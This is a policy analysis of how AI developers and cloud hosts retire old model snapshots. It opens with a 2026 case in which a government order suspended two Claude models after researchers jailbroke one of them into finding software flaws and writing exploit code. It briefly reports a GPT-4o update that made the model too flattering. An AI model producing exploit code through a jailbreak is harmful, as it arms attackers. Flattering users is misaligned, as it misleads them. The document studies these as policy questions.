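The clearest case of a company withdrawing a commercial model over a jailbreak involved Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, released on 9 June 2026. The US government ordered the withdrawal. The two share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards for general use.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company received an export control directive at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June. The directive, issued under rules that restrict what American companies may supply to foreigners, barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those in the United States and those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone's access. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026)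 called the order unprecedented and cited a US official who confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it.

The programmer Simon Willison (2026) ran a script that sent Fable 5 a one-word message about once a minute. His requests began to fail at 9:59 pm, four hours and 38 minutes after the order arrived.

The government acted on a report from Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They prompted the model to identify several software flaws, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one. The government regarded this as a way to get Mythos-level abilities out of Fable, according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026).

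Anthropic disagreed, reporting in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. It also reported that every model it tested, even the small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but if it is right, the order removed a model with unusually strong safeguards and left on sale several older ones that could do the same work.

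Anthropic then trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The government let selected US organisations back onto Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the order on 30 June, 18 days after issuing it. Users got Fable 5 back the next day. The new classifier also more often flags harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

The suspension also reached other hosts, since Anthropic promised on 30 June to restore access on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry as quickly as possible. Evidently a developer and its partners can withdraw a model everywhere at short notice when they must, even if they ordinarily retire it months apart.

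Anthropic argued that a narrow jailbreak should not be grounds for recalling a model available to hundreds of millions of people, and that recalling models on that basis across the industry would essentially halt new releases. Such a standard would be even harsher for old snapshots, because published jailbreaks usually work better on them. A workable rule for emergency retirement would have to account for how much harm the jailbreak adds, as Anthropic's draft severity scale does. Few jailbreaks on superseded models would justify retirement under such a rule.

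### Limiting who can use an old model

Closing an old model to new customers causes little disruption, because they have no software that depends on it. A host could do it on the day the replacement comes out, instead of waiting for the deprecation announcement or, as Microsoft does, until a year after launch. This would stop someone from opening an account just to use a jailbreak that the newest model resists.

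The exceptions are researchers who want to repeat earlier experiments and new customers in regions where the host has not yet offered the replacement. Existing customers can also lose access if the host defines "existing customer" narrowly. On Azure, a company that moves its work to a new subscription can no longer deploy its old version there, even though its product has not changed.

Cutting off inactive accounts helps mainly against stolen credentials. AWS may remove a customer's access to a legacy model after 15 days without use. That would also cut off a program that produces a monthly report, or a standby system that calls the old model only when the main one fails. OpenAI applies a longer limit to fine-tuning. Since 2 July 2026, organisations that have not run a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days cannot start new fine-tuning jobs. A 60-day limit on old snapshots would spare the monthly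 report but leave dormant accounts open to thieves for four times as long.

AWS lets developers raise a model's price late in its life on Bedrock. A higher price puts the most pressure on businesses that send a lot of text, but does little to deter someone who needs the model only briefly. The hypothetical jailbreak in the earlier example worked on the old version after two or three attempts on average, so even a tenfold price rise would add little to the cost of one harmful answer. Customers who can't leave, such as the Canadian family wellness application that must process its data in Canada, would pay more without becoming any safer.

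### Forced upgrades and better warnings

A forced upgrade, such as Azure's at retirement or Google's rerouting of some Gemini requests, removes the old weights while keeping the product running. If the host upgrades everyone, attackers lose the old version too, but exemptions such as Azure's for reserved capacity weaken the measure. However, Microsoft keeps its retirement dates fixed and tells customers it grants no extensions.

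A forced upgrade takes away the customer's chance to test the new version first. This may matter little for many small products, because few developers in Kim's migration study mentioned any testing. But a bank or hospital that tests every change would lose a real protection.

Some upgrades also can't happen automatically. Claude models from version 4.7 onward reject requests that set a non-default temperature, so if Anthropic redirected a program from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 5.5, any request that set one would fail.

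Providers risk losing few customers by pushing them to upgrade. In Kim's data, 8% of migrations that named a new model went to another company, and the share was 7% whether or not the commit reported a breakage. Another 16% added a second company's model alongside the first. Kim concludes that providers could give longer notice and still keep most of their customers. The same finding means that providers lose little business by giving short notice, so they have little commercial reason to change.

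Warnings that reach the software could speed up migration without breaking anything. Kim suggests that providers put a warning in every reply from a deprecated model, since an email to the account owner may not reach the people who maintain the software. Developers could add an automatic check that compares model names in their code with the providers' lists and stops a release before the shutdown date.

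OpenAI's API already returns a model's shutdown date, and Azure's returns its lifecycle status, but only when customers request it. Microsoft's documentation uses "deprecated" for a model that still works for existing customers, while its API uses "Deprecated" for one that has been retired. A program that waited for the API to return "Deprecated" would therefore warn customers only after the model had been retired.

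### Filters and retirement dates across hosts

A filter in front of the old snapshot can reduce both kinds of exposure without changing the weights that customers pinned, but it can change how their products behave. After the Fable 5 case, some ordinary coding requests that had worked began to trigger the classifier. New refusals may be more disruptive for customers who chose an old snapshot for its stability than for those who expect their model to change.

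Developers also have less reason to write filters for old models, because jailbreaks there will usually rank low on a severity scale like Anthropic's, and Anthropic promises to begin mitigation immediately only for the most severe class. When it restored Fable 5, it invited researchers to submit potential hacking jailbreaks through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. The programme covered jailbreaks found in Fable 5, so it gave researchers no particular encouragement to report that an old jailbreak still worked on Opus 4.6.

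Matching retirement dates across platforms would shorten the longest windows. In the earlier example, if Bedrock retired Sonnet 4.5 on Anthropic's date, the window would fall from 190 days to 61, and exposure through pinned applications would fall by more than 40%. But nearly half of the applications would still be using the model at retirement, compared with about one in nine on Bedrock's own date.

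AWS accepts the developer's schedule for GPT-6.1 Sol on Bedrock and sets no minimum period of availability of its own. It could agree to do the same for Claude if Anthropic wanted that. However, some businesses probably value Bedrock's longer notice and would lose it unless Anthropic lengthened its own.

### Longer notice or a shorter window

Longer notice gives customers more time to leave before shutdown, but it can also give attackers more time with the old model. Kim's regression allows a rough calculation of the benefit. The coefficient on the natural logarithm of the notice period was −1.36, so going from 60 to 180 days multiplies the odds of a late migration by

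e^(−1.36 × ln(180/60)) = 3^(−1.36) ≈ 0.22

This cuts the odds of being late to a little over a fifth of their previous value, but the number of late developers falls by less. If 89 out of 100 developers are late after 60 days' notice, the odds are 89 to 11, or about 8.1. Multiplying by 0.22 gives odds of about 1.8, or 64 late developers out of 100. The table shows the results for Kim's other two estimates, again starting from 89%.

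| Estimate | Coefficient | Odds multiplied by | Late after 180 days' notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected for false matches | −1.36 | 0.22 | 64% |
| Not corrected | −1.52 | 0.19 | 60% |
| With Google's models, using assumed notice periods | −0.95 | 0.35 | 74% |

An attacker with an account can use the model for the whole notice period, which triples from 60 days to 180. For pinned applications, the increase in exposure depends on when they migrate. Suppose 100 applications start on the model, and those that migrate in time do so at a steady rate. With 60 days' notice and 89 late migrations, the total exposure is about 5,700 application-days. With 180 days' notice and 64 late migrations, it is about 14,800. The longer notice prevents 25 late migrations but adds about 9,100 application-days of exposure, or roughly 360 for each late migration prevented.

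Whether shortening the window is worth it depends on what the jailbreak can make the old model do. A late migration can leave a product broken for weeks, while most days of exposure pass without an attack. The extra days are more dangerous if a jailbreak can make the model reveal private records than if it can only make it write rude jokes.

The regression shows that notice and lateness are associated, but notice may not be the cause. The Assistants API strongly influences the result, and providers did not assign notice periods at random. Anthropic's were mostly shorter than OpenAI's, so the estimate may partly reflect other differences between the two companies' customers. Developers were also late leaving OpenAI's GPT-4 vision preview far more often than its GPT-4 Turbo preview, although the notice periods differed by only two days.

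A host can avoid the trade-off by announcing a retirement earlier and keeping the same retirement date. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic announced that it would retire Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November. If it had announced that date on 3 June, customers would have had 180 days' notice and attackers would have had no extra time. But Anthropic would have had to plan its computing capacity further ahead, and it could not have recommended Sonnet 5.5 as the replacement in June because it had not released that model yet. The date would also need to be firm, since customers did not rush to leave Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose retirement date was movable.

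### Reasons to keep old models

Researchers need old models to test whether new ones are better. Liu and colleagues could compare ten OpenAI snapshots only because OpenAI was still serving them. The test that would settle Franco's doubts about Fable 5.1 requires Fable 5, and nobody outside Anthropic could run that test if the company had already retired the model. Anthropic counts the loss of models for ongoing and comparative studies as a downside of retirement.

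An older version can also be the safer one to return to. When an update made GPT-4o too flattering in April 2025, OpenAI withdrew the update. Businesses that lost access to Fable 5 in June 2026 could still use Anthropic's other models, which the order did not cover. A host that retired each snapshot on the day it released a successor would have nothing to fall back on if the successor turned out badly.

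Some users also depend on a particular model's manner, as many GPT-4o users did. Anthropic also treats retirement as a possible risk to safety and to the models' own welfare, because it is uncertain whether they have moral status, meaning interests that people ought to take into account. It has therefore committed to preserving models' weights and to holding "retirement interviews", in which staff ask a model for its views on being retired.

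Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through the whole process. Anthropic reports that the model asked for a way to share its reflections, and the company gave it a newsletter. Staff review the essays before posting them. Anthropic warns that a model's answers in these interviews can depend on the context and on how much it trusts the interviewer.

Nobody can jailbreak a model whose weights are only in storage, unless someone steals the files. Continued access, such as Anthropic allows to Opus 3, leaves a model open to jailbreaks. Strictly screened access by application could serve researchers and keep out most people who want an old model for its weaknesses. For a model that gives little dangerous help, Anthropic's more open arrangement may be a reasonable choice.

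### European Union law

Providers of general-purpose AI models such as GPT and Claude have had duties under the EU's AI Act since 2 August 2025. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111*, providers that placed a model on the market before that date must comply by 2 August 2027. The European Commission counts a model as placed on the market on the date its provider first makes it available, so continuing to sell an old model doesn't change that date.

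The Act's duties apply to models already on sale, but many of those models will be retired before the August 2027 deadline. OpenAI plans to shut down its remaining GPT-4o snapshots 200 days before it, and Anthropic has already retired Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. The deadline matters more for models that stay available longer than usual, such as Opus 3, if Anthropic still offers it then.

*Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act*, an analysis by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, says the later deadline applies to a customized model if both it and the original were on the market before August 2025. If both came later, they get no extra time. Neither case covers a business that fine-tunes the August 2024 GPT-4o in 2026.

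Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), another law firm's summary, says that the Commission's guidelines don't require retraining a model already on the market, or making it unlearn material, if this isn't feasible. Providers must disclose and justify any missing information. The guidelines are not legally binding, but they reflect how the Commission intends to enforce the Act. An old snapshot could therefore comply with its weights unchanged, though its provider would have to manage any serious misuse risk in other ways, such as filters.

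The Act may even give some businesses a reason to stay on an old model. It has separate rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. If a private operator's system is in use before those rules apply, they cover it only if its design later changes significantly. If regulators counted a switch to a new model as a significant change, a business could postpone its duties by staying on the old one until the host retired it. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

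Under *Article 93*, the European Commission may also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model of any age where this is necessary and appropriate. It may ask for measures to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, meaning harm on a very large scale. The AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, can first hold talks with the provider, and the Commission can make any promises the provider makes in those talks binding. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for these providers, including with fines, since 2 August 2026.

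It is less clear whether the Commission can use Article 93 against a model released before August 2025 whose provider still has until 2027 to comply. The article does not exclude such models, but a jailbreak on an old model would have to cause enough concern to make withdrawal necessary, which is unlikely if newer open-weight models give the same help freely.

### The EU's code of practice

The Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives companies a way to show that they meet their duties. Its safety chapter, which covers models with systemic risk, commits signatories to assessing and reducing risks "along the entire model lifecycle", including after release. They must monitor a model once it is on the market, repeat lighter evaluations at set points and take serious incidents into account.

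The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) cites a measure that applies the same lifecycle standard to safeguards. The institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) cites another, under which companies base decisions about both the release and the use of a model on whether its risks are acceptable. On this reading, a company that has signed can't assume an old model's risks are still acceptable just because it passed its tests at launch.

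Signatories must reassess their safety framework if the safeguards on at least one of their models have become, or are likely to become, materially less effective. A widely shared jailbreak that works on an old snapshot could meet that condition. If nothing triggers a reassessment sooner, they reassess every 12 months after placing a model on the market. The reassessment covers the company's processes and whether it is following them, and does not automatically require the company to fix or retire the model.

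The code also concentrates on the most capable models. The speaker in the talk *The EU Code of Practice* attributes this partly to a broad clause about "safer models". A superseded model is often less capable than its successor, so its provider may be able to argue that it needs less scrutiny. That argument is sound when the old model can do less harm, but weaker when it is nearly as capable and much easier to jailbreak.

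### The United States

The Fable 5 order showed that the Commerce Department can end access to a particular model within hours. A note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, describes the order as an escalation in the use of export controls. The government could presumably try the same with an older model, but it has focused on new ones. Around the same time, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small number of government-approved partners.

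An export order is also a poor tool for closing an old model's window. It restricts foreigners, so if Anthropic had been able to check nationality, American users with the same jailbreak would have kept their access. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

California's SB 53 takes a lighter approach based on disclosure. Transformer's *What the EU code of practice actually requires* described the bill in July 2025, when it would have made large developers publish their safety protocols and risk evaluations and report the most critical safety incidents. The bill defined a large developer as one that had trained, or started training, at least one model with more than 10^26 calculations. The enacted law requires a public report when a developer releases a new frontier model or substantially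 modifies an existing one, so an unchanged snapshot that stays on sale doesn't trigger another report, even if people have since found many jailbreaks for it. New York's RAISE Act, which also focuses on disclosure and incident reports, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### Developers' own safety frameworks

Companies' safety frameworks mostly tie protections to what a model can do, which is why Anthropic gave extra biological safeguards to Opus 4 in May 2025 but not to Sonnet 3.7. A new jailbreak doesn't make Sonnet 3.7 more capable, so under this approach a jailbreak alone would not require Anthropic to add those safeguards. The EU's code similarly has signatories describe the safeguards that each tier of risk requires.

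Anthropic made a similar distinction in its promises to the US government after the Fable 5 suspension. It offered early access for testing only for models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security. But it also promised to investigate significant jailbreaks, notify the government and share any new safeguards for testing, and it did not limit this to new models. If Anthropic applies that promise to every model it serves, the government would at least learn of a serious jailbreak that works only on an old snapshot, and could press for a fix.
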